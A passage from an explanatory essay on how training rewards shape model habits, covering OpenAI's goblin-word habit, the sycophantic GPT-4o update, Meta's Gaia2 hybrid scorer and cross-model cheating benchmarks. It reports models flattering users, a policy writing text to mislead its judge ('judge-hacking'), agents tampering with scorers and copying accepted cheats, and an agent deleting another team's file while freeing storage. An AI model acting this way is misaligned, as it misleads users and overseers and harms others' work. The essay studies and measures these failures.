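Comparing responses to the same task controls for subject matter, but it doesn't show that the words themselves caused the higher reward. The responses with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, which the reward was meant to encourage. OpenAI could test this by replacing "goblin" with an ordinary word and scoring the response again. Either way, training would have made the word more common, because a high score for a response typically reinforces all of its tokens.

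The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but the habit also spread to responses without them, where goblin mentions increased by nearly the same proportion during training. One reason is that the same parameters produce both kinds of response, so what a model learns under one set of instructions can affect its behaviour under another.

Reusing a model's responses as training data can spread a habit. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example responses, and developers often take some of those examples from earlier training runs. If the examples include rewarded responses that mention goblins, the next model learns to mention goblins before its own reinforcement learning begins. OpenAI found many such examples in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also found that mentioning raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become a habit, although most mentions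 of frogs were legitimate.

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and creature mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. OpenAI never offered the personality in GPT-5.5, but that model mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had, because its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause. OpenAI removed the reward from training and filtered out training data containing creature words. It also added an instruction in Codex telling GPT-5.5 to avoid those words.

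A scorer that reads one response at a time would probably have missed this problem, because a single "little goblin" is harmless and the fault was how often the word appeared across many responses. A simple program could have counted the word, but only after someone knew which word to count. The language-model agent in Wang and colleagues' experiments compared early and late responses, which could reveal such a habit even if nobody knew the word in advance.

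### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

A year earlier, a different reward contributed to a more serious problem. OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on April 24, 2025, and began withdrawing it four days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

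OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. New responses sampled during training have no user ratings, so OpenAI presumably used a model to predict the ratings, though it does not describe this step. The update also included newer data and changes to memory. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

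Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but changes that are harmless alone can cause trouble together. As an invented example, suppose the primary scorer gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while each of two new scorers gives the honest answer 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9.

| Scorers | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Primary only | 0.80 | 0.50 |
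| Primary (80%) and one new scorer (20%) | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Primary (60%) and both new scorers (20% each) | 0.64 | 0.66 |

With either new scorer alone, the honest answer still scores higher. With both, the flattering answer scores 0.02 higher, so training starts to favour flattery. The lead is small, but GRPO would magnify it by dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards.

OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. A small share of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive results from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

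The trial was poorly suited to finding this problem because OpenAI's usual measures in such trials include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the new reward used. If users tend to approve of flattery, both the reward and the trial will favour it. Similarly, the reference judge in Liu and colleagues' experiments shared a weakness with the training judge.

OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also decided that problems with a model's behaviour or personality could block a release even when the measurements looked good. It planned an additional testing phase for volunteer users.

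### A hybrid scorer for agents

A scorer for agents that act on a user's behalf can check their actions as well as their text. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a scorer built at Meta for tasks in a simulated smartphone with email, a calendar, shopping and other apps. Developers can use the scorer to test and train agents.

People wrote a list of the correct actions for each task. The scorer ignores searching and reading, which change nothing, and compares every other action with that list. Programs check that the agent used the right tools the right number of times, that exact details such as identification numbers match, that no action came before one it depended on, and that timed actions happened on time. A language-model judge uses a rubric to grade only flexible text, such as the wording of a message. A rollout passes only if it includes every required action.

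Froger and colleagues tested this hybrid and a judge working alone on 450 rollouts that people had labelled:

| Scorer | Agreement with people | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| Hybrid | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

If agreement is the share of verdicts that matched, these figures imply about 31% of the rollouts were correct. The judge alone then accepted about a third of the incorrect ones, while the hybrid accepted fewer than one in a hundred. J is therefore about 0.5 for the judge alone and 0.95 for the hybrid.

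The difference would be larger for a weaker policy. The best open-weight model in their tests completed about 20% of the tasks. At that success rate and with the same error rates, about 61% of the rollouts that the judge alone rewarded would be failures, compared with about 2% for the hybrid.

The hybrid's judge is Llama 3.3 70B, which completed only 4.4% of the tasks when tested as an agent. It can still work well as a judge because it only has to compare text with what the task required.

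During training, however, a policy learned to write text that misled the judge into accepting actions that should have failed. Froger and colleagues call this "judge-hacking" and added checks against such text. The programs limited where the policy could exploit the scorer, since no wording could make a wrong identification number match. The precision of 0.99 was measured on a fixed set of rollouts, so the repaired scorer may do worse in training.

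### How often released models cheat

Outside organisations can measure whether released models cheat without knowing much about how the developers trained them. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a reward-hacking test of 20 models. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

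Each score below is the share of runs that involved cheating, averaged over the scenarios. The figures for Claude and Grok come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), and the figure for Gemini 3.8 Flash comes from Faisal.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
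| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small differences in score mean little with only 25 scenarios. For example, a model that cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the others would score 0.8%. The large differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

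*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, also reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. Across 475 cybersecurity runs per model, the rate ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to a Chinese news report, *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026). These rates aren't comparable with Gray Swan's because the tasks and the definitions of cheating differ.

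None of these rates can be attributed to a particular kind of scorer, because developers don't disclose enough about the rewards used to train most of these models. The 2026 reports also suggest that a typical model learns from several kinds of scorer at once. The models differ in size, pretraining data, algorithms and safety training as well. Google's three models in the table range from 8.0% to 62.8%, but the results don't show whether their scorers differed. According to 茄子, AISI thinks cheating depends heavily on training techniques, including alignment training, and not just on how capable a model is, which leaves many possible causes besides the scorer.

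How often a model cheats also depends on the test. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on 20,111 agents built from six leading models. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Some agents then moved on to a new problem with no record of earlier work. There, 70% of those that had previously seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. These differences arose without further training. The experiments on reward-seeking suggest that a model may also cheat less when it believes that a grader rewards honesty.

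Showing that the scorer caused a habit requires a controlled comparison, and OpenAI's accounts don't include one either. The GPT-4o update changed several things at once. The goblin audit linked one reward to the creature words, but it didn't measure how much that reward, the personality's instructions and imitation of earlier responses each contributed to the habit.

These accounts do cover things that the controlled experiments mostly leave out. Those experiments usually follow one policy through one training run, whereas the habit of mentioning goblins passed from one model to the next through reused data and outlasted the personality that had encouraged it. The GPT-4o update showed how rewards can interact when a company combines many of them, and how a test can share a reward's bias. But developers can report only the problems they notice. Employees and users could spot an odd word like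 "goblin", but a reward that made a model slightly less willing to admit mistakes could go unnoticed for much longer.
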